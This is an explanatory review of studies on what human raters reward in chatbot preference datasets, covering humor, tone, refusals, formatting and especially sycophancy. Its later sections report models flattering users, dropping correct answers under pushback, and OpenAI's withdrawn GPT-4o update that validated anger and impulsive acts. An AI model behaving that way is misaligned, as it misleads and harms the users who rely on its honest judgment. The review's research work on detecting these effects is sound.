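People also decide for themselves whether to join a panel. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports a survey on willingness to join a panel that combines people and AI. Those who said they would probably join were more positive about AI, more often male, and further to the political right than those who wouldn't. Balancing a panel by age and ethnicity doesn't correct for a difference in attitude to AI.

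PRISM's participants had to keep talking to whichever model they scored highest. Kirk and colleagues note that some may have given the top score to an offensive or controversial model because they expected a more interesting conversation.

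## Humor, informality and refusals: the same trait scored in five datasets, 2025

Researchers have mostly studied each kind of feedback source with its own measures, so it's hard to compare a subreddit's taste for sarcasm with an Arena voter's taste for long answers. In October 2025 Movva and colleagues applied one method to seven preference datasets, in work they later presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They concentrated on five: Reddit (from SHP-2), LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness may dominate those choices.

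### Finding traits without a list

Movva's team looked for whatever regularly distinguishes two responses to the same prompt. Most earlier studies measured a preset list of traits, such as politeness or sarcasm, so they missed any trait the researchers hadn't thought of.

The method starts with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers (1,536 in this case) that represents the meaning of a text, so similar texts have similar lists. The researchers computed an embedding for each response and subtracted one from the other:

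$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

Whatever the two responses share largely cancels out. If both explain how to clean a carpet but only one is full of slang, the difference should mostly reflect the slang.

People can't read meaning off 1,536 numbers, so the team trained a sparse autoencoder for each dataset. This small neural network converts the difference between two responses into 32 numbers, called features, sets most of them to zero, and rebuilds an approximation of the original difference from the rest. Keeping only about four nonzero numbers per pair, on average, pushes each feature toward one recurring contrast. A positive value means response A has more of the trait, a negative value means B has more, and zero means there is no difference.

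At this stage, each feature was a number with no description. To describe it, GPT-5 read five pairs of responses in which the feature was especially strong and wrote how the responses differed, for example "uses informal or slang language". It did this five times with different samples. To test the descriptions, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read 300 other pairs and marked which response fit each description better. The researchers kept the description whose marks correlated best with the feature, and dropped the feature if even that correlation wasn't statistically significant.

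In a test across all seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of condensing data. The descriptions are still rough labels. Their average correlation with the features was 0.33, so a feature described as "joke" also responds to things other than jokes.

### From a feature to a win rate

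None of these steps uses the raters' choices. To bring them in, the researchers fitted a regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma \ell), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

$D$ is 1 if response A has more of the trait and 0 if B does. Pairs that do not differ in the trait are excluded. $\ell$ is the difference in word count. $\beta$ is the coefficient on the trait, $\gamma$ is the coefficient on length, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

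Suppose $\beta$ is 0.28 and the two responses are equally long. The researchers shuffled which response was A, so the trait should help A as much as it helps B, which makes $\alpha$ −0.14. Response A then wins 53.5% of the time when it has more of the trait, because $\sigma(-0.14 + 0.28) = 0.535$, and 46.5% of the time when B has more. The win-rate change is the difference, 7 percentage points.

A change of +7 means that the response with the trait wins 53.5% of the time, not 57%. Its advantage over an even chance is half the published number.

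Longer responses usually win, so a raw comparison would penalize one-liners partly for being short. The regression controls for length by estimating how a joke would do against advice of the same length, so an actual one-liner may do worse than the estimate.

### How much the features explain

Movva's team used AUC to measure how well the features predict choices. AUC is how often a model gives response A a better chance of winning in a pair that A won than in a pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. Averaged over the five datasets, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applied sparse autoencoders to six datasets, similarly found that 5 to 10 concepts account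 for much of what predicts a choice.

The features recovered 93% of the reward model's improvement on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where their AUC was 0.587 against the reward model's 0.789. One possible reason is that the features come from the responses alone. When the researchers let the prompt interact with the responses' embeddings, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, while the average gain across datasets was less than 0.01. Even so, most of what decided the choices in HH-RLHF is missing from its list of features. A trait on that list may still have a real effect, but it explains only a small part of those choices.

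Other checks supported the autoencoder's features. Some Community Alignment raters wrote explanations of their choices, which the autoencoder never saw. An AI judge found that 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted choices and found all of them clear and 41 useful. Two runs on HH-RLHF with different random starting points produced similar features.

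Movva's method also found patterns that an earlier tool, Inverse Constitutional AI, had missed. That tool, developed by Findeis and colleagues, uses a language model to propose principles that explain individual choices. Of the top 50 features from each method, 43 of Movva's were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of the older tool's. None of the older tool's features captured Arena voters' dislike of refusals, which was the largest effect on Arena.

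### Twelve traits in five datasets

A feature from Reddit's autoencoder has no exact counterpart in PRISM's, so Movva and colleagues compared the datasets directly on 12 traits general enough to appear in several of them. GPT-5-mini read 10,000 random pairs from each dataset and marked which response, if either, had more of each trait. For each trait, they then calculated win-rate changes as before, leaving out any dataset in which the trait distinguished fewer than 5% of pairs.

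They published the sizes as bars in a chart, without exact figures, and singled out these directions:

| Trait | Gains | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of substantive advice | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone (jokes, exclamations, emojis) | Arena (strongly), Reddit | PRISM (its largest effect), HH-RLHF |
| Critical stance that emphasizes harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
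| Direct answer with specific details | Across datasets | – |
| Headings, lists and other structure | Across datasets | – |

Reddit and Arena tended to fall on one side, and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. This split also separates volunteers from paid participants, but the two groups judged different prompts and responses.

The directions of the effects are easier to compare than their sizes. For PRISM, the researchers used only each participant's highest- and lowest-scoring replies. For Reddit, they used the stricter filter, which requires a twofold lead in votes. Both rules keep only clear preferences, which probably makes the effects look larger than they would across all the choices people made.

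### Jokes and slang

Exact effect sizes are available for the features from each dataset's own autoencoder, and on Reddit the effect of jokes is tiny. A joke or one-liner in place of detailed guidance changes the win rate by +3 points, so the joke wins about 51.5% of the time. A similar feature, a curt and dismissive quip with no practical advice, changes it by −3 points. Both effects are probably too small to distinguish from zero, since only 12 of Reddit's 25 features had a statistically significant effect and 15 had larger effects than either of these.

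Jokes do little or no harm to a reply on Reddit, unlike in a source where jokes lose. This does not show that Redditors love jokes in general. The average may also combine opposite tastes in different subreddits, each of which supplied at most 1,000 pairs.

Other informal traits do better than humor on Reddit. Slang and colloquial language add 7 points, and anecdotes or encouragement in place of practical guidance add 10.

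In HH-RLHF, a neutral tone without profanity gains 14 points. In PRISM, a neutral, formal tone that avoids inflammatory or partisan language gains 9. People can dislike swearing or partisan insults and still accept slang such as "gonna", so neither result is the exact reverse of Reddit's +7 for slang. The 12-trait comparison uses a broad trait that covers jokes, exclamations and emojis, so PRISM's participants may object to only some of these.

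The wording of the joke trait matters even more, because GPT-5-mini looked for a flippant joke *instead of* substantive advice. A rater who marks down "buy a red carpet" as an answer to a question about wine stains may be objecting to the missing advice, and might have enjoyed the same joke at the end of a useful answer. The HH-RLHF result therefore doesn't show that raters dislike humor.

### Refusals

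Refusals have some of the largest effects in the data. A response that refuses the user's request loses 31 points on Arena, so it wins only about 34.5% of the time against an equally long response that doesn't refuse.

| Source | What the response does | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
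| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Deflects or expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 | 22% |

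Movva's team read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. The refusals were mostly responses to toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly chose the response that complied. The requests varied in seriousness. One user asked the models to write an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who had evidently eaten the others. One model declined because of the implied harm, and the other wrote a black comedy, which won. Other winning responses were sexual stories that most companies wouldn't want their chatbots to write. Reversing the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs made a reward model trained on Arena data much safer.

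Voters may simply dislike being refused, whatever the subject. To test this for sexual content, the researchers removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused, about 9% of the data. The 14-point penalty for avoiding such content didn't change. But a closely related feature, explicit or erotic content instead of a refusal, gained only 1 point. The two features should give similar results, so the evidence that Arena's voters favor sexual content is weaker than the evidence that they reject refusals.

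Raters in HH-RLHF and Arena both disliked non-answers, but they seem to have opposite preferences on harmful requests, which a chatbot arguably shouldn't fulfill. HH-RLHF raters marked responses down by 14 points for deflecting or pleading uncertainty. This applied to 23% of pairs, compared with 9% for their preference for refusing violent or illegal requests. In much of HH-RLHF, the preference for refusing also follows from the task, since workers were asked to pick out the more harmful reply.

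In PRISM, by contrast, participants penalized replies on controversial topics that either declined to give an opinion or firmly took a side. Neutral, on-topic discussion of religion gained 9 points, and substantive information in response to a question about abortion gained 11. A reply that explains several positions and engages with each would satisfy both preferences. A reward model that learned from PRISM only to avoid refusals would miss the penalty for firmly taking a side.

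### Directness and formatting

Two traits do well almost everywhere. Direct, practical answers gain 36 points in Community Alignment, and concise, direct advice gains 31 on Reddit. In HH-RLHF, giving advice without first asking a clarifying question gains 7. These results are unsurprising, since people who ask a question generally want an answer, but they are a useful check on the method. The more surprising reversals would be hard to believe if the results had shown raters preferring irrelevant replies in any dataset.

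Headings, lists and bold text gain 19 points on Arena. In Community Alignment, narrative prose loses 48 points to lists, winning only about 26% of the time. This is the largest effect in any of the five datasets.

On smaller features, however, raters favored simpler responses. Responses without lists or multiple options gain 6 points on Arena, where visitors who like headings may still prefer a single answer when they ask for one. PRISM's participants slightly favored a single general answer over step-by-step instructions.

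Individuals also disagree about formatting more than the averages suggest. Many Community Alignment raters judged enough conversations for Movva's team to estimate each person's taste. Prose versus lists divided these raters more than any other feature in the dataset. An estimated 18% of them preferred prose, so a trait that wins in every source can still be wrong for nearly one user in five.

### A second way of measuring the same traits

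Findeis and colleagues provide a check on some of these results. They fixed a list of 40 traits in advance, had a different AI judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) mark them, and compared Arena, PRISM and MultiPref. They again measure strength, which multiplies the share of pairs that differ in a trait by $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the trait's win rate in those pairs.

The factor $2p - 1$ is a version of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. It also closely resembles Movva's win-rate change. If slang wins 53.5% of the time, $2p - 1$ is 0.07, or 7 points. But strength doesn't control for length, and it gives little weight to a trait if the responses differ on it in only a few pairs.

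The check is independent in its method but not in its data, because both teams used PRISM and the same 2024 release of Arena votes. Converted to win rates, the results for Arena and PRISM are:

| Response that... | Arena: share of pairs | Arena: win rate | Arena: strength | PRISM: share of pairs | PRISM: win rate | PRISM: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more polite | 42% | 50.5% | 0.01 | 58% | 63% | 0.15 |
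| is more formal | 46% | 53% | 0.03 | 59% | 64.5% | 0.17 |
| is more casual | 12% | 60% | 0.02 | 17% | 35% | −0.05 |
| uses more humor | 5% | 69% | 0.02 | 1% | 42% | 0.00 |
| refuses to answer | 7% | 12.5% | −0.05 | 16% | 33.5% | −0.05 |
| has more structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 | 20% | 73% | 0.09 |

The reversal on informality holds up. PRISM's participants favored polite and formal replies and marked down casual ones, while Arena's voters were indifferent to politeness and favored the more casual reply when the two differed in casualness. Yet formal replies also won slightly more than half the time on Arena. The judge found differences in formality in nearly four times as many pairs as differences in casualness, so the two traits aren't simple opposites in these data.

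The second method adds less for humor. The funnier response won 69% of the time on Arena, but only 1% of PRISM's pairs differed in humor. PRISM has roughly 8,000 conversations, so the funnier response's 42% win rate there comes from about 80 of them, too few to rule out an even split. MultiPref is more informative. Its annotators liked polite responses almost as much as PRISM's participants did, with a strength of 0.14, yet they chose the funnier response in 73% of the pairs that differed in humor, which were 2% of the total. Raters who value politeness don't necessarily dislike jokes, at least when the joke doesn't replace the answer.

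Strength can misrepresent how raters feel about a trait. Arena's voters chose the refusing response in only one case out of eight, while PRISM's participants chose it in one out of three. Yet the strength for refusals is −0.05 in both datasets, because PRISM contains more than twice as many pairs in which only one response refuses. The strength for formatting is lower on PRISM, even though PRISM's participants favored structure more consistently than Arena's voters when the formatting differed. A developer who wants to know what raters like should look at the win rate and the share of pairs separately.

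The two methods also give different win rates for refusals on Arena, 34.5% with Movva's refusal feature and 12.5% with Gemini. Movva's feature is active in 16% of pairs, probably including mild or partial refusals, whereas Gemini marked a refusal in only 7%. Counting only the plain cases would give a more extreme result. Multiplying each effect by its share of pairs gives about −0.05 for both methods.

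Tone is harder for an AI judge to score than length or formatting. In a separate test, Findeis and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 compare various chatbots with GPT-4o. Gemini rated GPT-5.1-Chat barely more casual (0.03), while Claude rated it much more casual (0.63). One judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), and the other rated it less polite (−0.22). Two members of the research team also labeled 101 Arena pairs by hand, and their agreement on whether the responses differed in politeness was barely above chance.

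The exact figures for politeness and casualness depend on the judge. The contrast between Arena and PRISM is more reliable, because Gemini judged both datasets and any quirk in how it scored politeness would have affected both. An informal tone also helped on Arena and hurt in PRISM when the judge was GPT-5-mini, which comes from a different company.

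## Criticism and agreement with the user

The comparison across five datasets found another reversal, over criticism. Replies that take a critical stance and stress harms are favored on Reddit and disfavored in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues call this trait "anti-sycophantic", but the label conflates criticizing the subject under discussion with contradicting the user. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users who need correction or doubt. If the label does fit, Community Alignment's raters, whom Meta recruited to express their own values, were rewarding flattery.

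### A harsh reply can still flatter

A tenant tells a chatbot that a landlord ignored black mold for six months and that the tenant's daughter now has breathing problems. The tenant plans to open several accounts and destroy the landlord's ratings. One possible reply condemns the landlord's negligence and approves of the plan. This reply is critical and stresses harm, yet agrees with the user entirely. A better reply would sympathize, point out that posting from several accounts amounts to faking reviews, and suggest one honest review and a report to the housing authorities. The example comes from a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026).

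Optimism can also contradict the user. If someone says they're too old to learn to draw, an encouraging reply disagrees with them.

In Community Alignment, optimistic framing that leaves out social and systemic critique gains 12 points, so it wins about 56% of the time against an equally long reply. The 36-point gain for direct, practical answers partly reflects the same preference, because that feature also includes not turning the question into an ethical or systemic critique. Replies that emphasize sustainability lose 34 points. In one case a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing reply said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or thrift shopping. The advice was irrelevant to the request, and the user had made no claim to agree or disagree with. Movva and colleagues doubt that the raters were hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of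 them placed themselves at the political center or left.

Reddit users' preference for criticism doesn't show that they like being corrected. Two features in the Reddit data come closer to measuring disagreement with the person asking. Cautionary and corrective advice has an effect of zero, and answering without challenging the question's premise gains only 1 point. Most voters didn't ask the question, so the assumptions being criticized are usually someone else's.

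### The earlier case against human feedback

The belief that raters reward agreement comes in large part from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first showed that five chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" They then looked for the cause in 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.

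GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 traits, and a regression estimated how much each trait affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive traits. But no single trait changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. The paper concluded that the data "somewhat incentivizes" matching the user's beliefs.

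The regression couldn't show whether raters rewarded agreement when the user was wrong, because it gave agreement the same weight whether the user's belief was true or false. Including truthfulness as a separate trait partly allows for this.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to compare replies that persuasively agreed with a user's false belief against replies that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

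These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, so the agreeing replies probably didn't flatter them. They also had no internet access, and each agreeing reply was the one a reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The result is better evidence that raters believe persuasive falsehoods than that they enjoy agreement. The crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive replies were misled in a similar way.

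*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) notes that later papers often repeated the explanation without testing it against earlier stages of training.

### Checking whether the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an AI grader that first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then rates the reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Combining the label and the rating separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement.

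In one test prompt, the user asserts that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. Replying that the science is complex and still debated counts as inappropriate agreement, even without saying the user is right, because it treats a settled question as open.

Three of the researchers labeled 299 replies by hand, and the grader matched their majority label on 275. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority found none. Its absolute rates are therefore probably too high, though a comparison between chosen and rejected replies should be less affected.

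The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783. For each pair they compared the agreeability score $s$ of the chosen reply with that of the rejected one:

$$\text{margin} = \Pr(s_{\text{chosen}} > s_{\text{rejected}}) - \Pr(s_{\text{chosen}} < s_{\text{rejected}})$$

Since Community Alignment offers four replies at a time, they paired the chosen reply with each of the other three.

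| Dataset | Margin | Chosen reply more agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | Equal | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, which is fair for the data as a whole, but the margins are small partly because so many pairs tie on agreeability. Among the pairs that differ, the more agreeable reply wins 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. A 59% win rate is about as large an advantage as formatting has on Arena, although the agreeability figures aren't adjusted for length.

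The results by type of claim matter more:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
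| Unsupported, about the user's self-image | – | – | −7.7 |

Raters favor agreeable replies much less when the user is wrong, which would be surprising if they liked flattery for its own sake. In HH-RLHF, the margin in favor of agreeable replies drops from about 15 points on valid claims to 3.4 on invalid moral ones. In Community Alignment, it turns slightly negative. Much of the overall preference for agreeable replies therefore comes from cases where agreeing was right. This is the main reason Bhattacharjee and colleagues reject the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

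A second measure supports them. In HH-RLHF, the chosen reply was only 2.3 percentage points more likely than the rejected one to contain inappropriate agreement. The difference was 2.0 points on Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also avoided replies that challenge a user who is right. On Arena, the chosen reply was 4.1 points less likely to do this, about twice the size of the preference for inappropriate agreement. Some of the preference for agreeable replies may therefore be a reasonable dislike of unfounded contradiction.

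### What remains of the flattery theory

Arena does not fit this reassuring account well. Its margin is larger on invalid moral claims (+23.4) than on valid ones. Its overall margin also grows with the harm that wrongly agreeing could do, from 7.8 points when potential harm is low to 16.3 when it is high. In HH-RLHF, the overall margin shrinks from 12.5 to 2.9 as potential harm rises.

Arena's users do not always want agreement, though. The margin was −3.5 when they made an invalid claim but signaled that they were open to criticism. Across the datasets, the preference for agreeable replies was stronger when users were defensive or seemed to want validation, and Arena had the largest share of such users.

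The figures for single types of claim are less certain than the overall margins. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say only that each figure draws on more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on +23.4 would be about 13 points either way, and the true value behind −2.3 could easily be zero. Each conversation also takes the label of its least valid claim, and the average Arena conversation contains two or three claims. A conversation in the "invalid, moral or interpersonal" row might therefore combine a false factual claim with a sound moral one.

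The choice of grader matters too. The overall margins were also positive in all three datasets when two other AI models did the grading. But any two graders agreed on which reply was more agreeable, or that the two tied, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. The team did not use the other graders to check the breakdown by type of claim.

Community Alignment also has this problem. Among its American raters, the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1, based on 375 pairs from about 125 choices among four replies. The margin on contested claims about the user's self-image was −14.2. Three of the paper's authors also helped create Community Alignment, which comes out best in their comparison.

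Some of what researchers count as sycophancy is warmth. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice, two-thirds of them from PRISM. Compared with the rejected replies, the preferred ones validated the user's feelings more and used more indirect language, but they did not accept the user's framing of the problem more often. Raters apparently liked a gentle manner without demanding agreement. *FIGS* (2026) objects to counting warmth as sycophancy. In its experiments, most of the cold replies designed to get the lowest possible sycophancy scores from ELEPHANT failed a separate test of whether a reply gives the user appropriate validation.

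This distinction also helps explain Community Alignment's two results. Its raters marked down replies that raised systemic problems when the user had asked for practical help, but they barely favored replies that agreed with the user's claims. Someone who wants outfit ideas without a lecture may still want to hear that their business plan won't work. The two studies also used different conversations, since Movva's team included requests that contain no claim and Bhattacharjee's team removed them.

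Training can still turn a weak preference for agreement into a strong habit, as Juzek and Ward argued for overused words. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the initial direction of the change depends on a covariance. Let $a$ be 1 if a reply endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't, let $r$ be the reply's score from the reward model, and let $q$ be the share of replies that endorse the belief before training. Then

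$$\mathrm{Cov}(a, r) = q(1-q)\left(\bar r_{\text{endorsing}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\right)$$

If replies that endorse the user's claim score higher on average, training at first makes them more common, even if the gap is small. The average doesn't show why they score higher. If most user claims in its training data are valid, a reward model may learn to favor agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they audited the labels without training models on them.

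Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three small open models. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

By this argument, earlier stages are mostly to blame, but the argument has one large gap. Larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so raters' tastes may have entered through those answers. Yang and colleagues also tracked a pattern of internal activity that goes with agreeing with the user. In all three model families, the pattern was stronger in chosen replies than in rejected ones. It was weaker in the Stanford data from Reddit than in the other training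 data, but that result describes how Redditors write, since the test did not compare winning comments with losing ones.

Studies of people who use sycophantic models are less reassuring than these audits. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which users rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the models again. In another experiment, participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased, so they would be unlikely to mark down the flattery when giving feedback.

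### Thumbs-up from ChatGPT's users

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a chatbot trained partly on ratings from its own users within days of releasing it. ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike the raters behind most preference data, they judge a single reply instead of comparing two, often while working on something of their own. OpenAI gives them no rubric. A reply that corrects a user's plan can be helpful and still get a thumbs-down.

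OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller of the company's two accounts. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

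The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. A reply that supports a user's anger at someone else may sound very critical, like the reply to the tenant with the moldy apartment.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later account gave more causes. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

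About the ratings, OpenAI said only that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the problem. It did not estimate how much the ratings contributed or publish a test of the model trained without them. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI balanced its reward signals badly, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings cause sycophancy on their own. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

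User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, measuring their thumbs ratings, their choices between replies and their usage, and the results were good. Its standard evaluations also looked good, though none of the evaluations it required before launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it.

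## Do the raters or the task cause the reversals?

The same joke or informal tone can win over raters at one source and put them off at another. It's tempting to conclude that the sources attract different people, but those people also faced different tasks. At least six differences could turn raters for or against the suggestion to buy a red carpet:

| Possible cause | How it could reverse the effect of the joke |
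|---|---|
| People | Reddit's voters enjoy jokes more than Anthropic's crowdworkers do, wherever they read them |
| Norms | The same person upvotes the joke on Reddit and marks it down in a paid task |
| Prompts | Arena's visitors ask for something funny more often |
| Replies | Redditors write better jokes than an early chatbot |
| Instructions | Anthropic asked its workers for the more helpful reply, and nobody asked Reddit's voters for anything |
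| Noise | Some raters choose carelessly or at random |

Only a difference in norms is platform culture in the strict sense.

The effect of noise is the easiest to limit. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of poor vote on open comparison sites: votes from people who don't care, votes meant to promote a particular model, and arbitrary choices between replies that are hard to tell apart. Careless and arbitrary votes weaken a preference but don't reverse it. If a share $n$ of raters choose at random and the rest choose the reply with some trait at a rate of $p$, that reply wins at a rate of

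$$(1-n)\,p + \frac{n}{2}$$

If 60% of attentive raters prefer a reply and 30% of all raters choose at random, the reply still wins 57% of the time. Random voting could account for a tiny effect like that of jokes on Reddit, but not for strong preferences in opposite directions. On Arena, refusals won only 12.5% of the time by one measure. At most a quarter of the voters could have been choosing at random, and only if every other voter rejected the refusals.

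### Why whole datasets can't separate the causes

People wrote the replies in the Reddit data, and models wrote those in the other four datasets. Anthropic's raters judged chatbots from 2022 or earlier, while the Arena votes come from summer 2024, when chatbots were far better. The raters in HH-RLHF may have preferred replies without jokes because the early chatbot's jokes were bad.

Raters' standards may also have changed between those years. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters' choices between two unchanged models held steady in 2024 but varied more in 2023. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner fell as much as 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level. Few people were voting then, and on few models, so the drop may not mean much.

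The trait effects are also correlations. Movva and colleagues held the length of the replies constant but not the kind of request, and they acknowledge that they can't be sure the traits influenced anyone's choice. A difference in prompts could reverse an effect even if people at every source had the same taste. Suppose they all choose the joke 70% of the time when the prompt invites one and 30% of the time when it doesn't. The joke would then win 62% of the time at a source where 80% of the prompts invite jokes, but 38% of the time at a source where only 20% do.

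Comparing PRISM with Community Alignment partly gets around this problem. Both asked participants to start a conversation about values, but the two projects produced the replies differently. As a result, PRISM's replies vary mostly in style and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's vary mostly in content.

The preferences Movva's team found follow this difference closely. In PRISM, many of the largest effects concern refusing, staying neutral or taking a side. In Community Alignment, replies gained 17 points for recommending concrete activities instead of giving advice about mindset, and lost 7 for suggesting lesser-known options. The same group of people could have produced both lists, given such different replies to choose from, so the lists alone don't show that PRISM's participants care about candor and Community Alignment's about practicality.

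The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because two-thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are in languages other than English, Meta supplied some of the prompts, and the two teams recruited people differently. The comparison also does more to explain why different preferences show up than why one preference reverses.

Replies can contribute to a reversal when a trait occurs with irrelevance more often in one dataset than in the other. A model that has to write replies with diverse values may bring up sustainability whether or not it's relevant, as in the request for formal outfits. A critical comment on Reddit is more likely to criticize the thing under discussion. Raters who dislike irrelevance would then seem to dislike criticism in the first dataset but not in the second.

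Meta's training experiment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is cleaner evidence about the effect of replies, because it kept the prompts, the labeler and the criterion the same. A small model learned traditional values from deliberately varied replies but not from ordinary ones, and neither people nor norms can explain that difference. However, the replies changed how much the model learned and didn't reverse a clear preference.

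### The same items under different instructions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of instructions by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third made the same decision as the second with only a short definition.

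| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (0 = none, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 74% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the detailed guidelines almost certainly caused the higher agreement. People given only a short definition apparently relied on their own views. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers little guidance on what "helpful" meant, so its instructions are a weak explanation for their dislike of jokes. The instructions are a much stronger explanation for the preference for refusals in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, where workers were asked to pick the more harmful reply.

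OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT were detailed, which may be why its reward models predicted the choices of held-out contractors almost as well as those of the contractors whose data they were trained on. But Röttger and colleagues studied hate speech labeling, which isn't the same as choosing between chatbot replies, and they measured how much people agreed, not whether the guidelines led them to label more posts as hateful.

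Whether people read or hear a reply also affects how they rate it. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares ratings of identical content presented as text and as audio. Listeners were less sensitive to length than readers, and they explained their preferences more by reference to the user and less by the depth of the content. An apparent preference for long answers may therefore depend partly on being able to skim them.

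### When different people judge the same replies

Experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs in MultiPref, and so did an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues measured the strength of 40 traits for each kind of judge. These five traits had the largest differences, with two figures for each human group because the researchers divided its labels into two sets:

| Response that... | Experts | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 Turbo |
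|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
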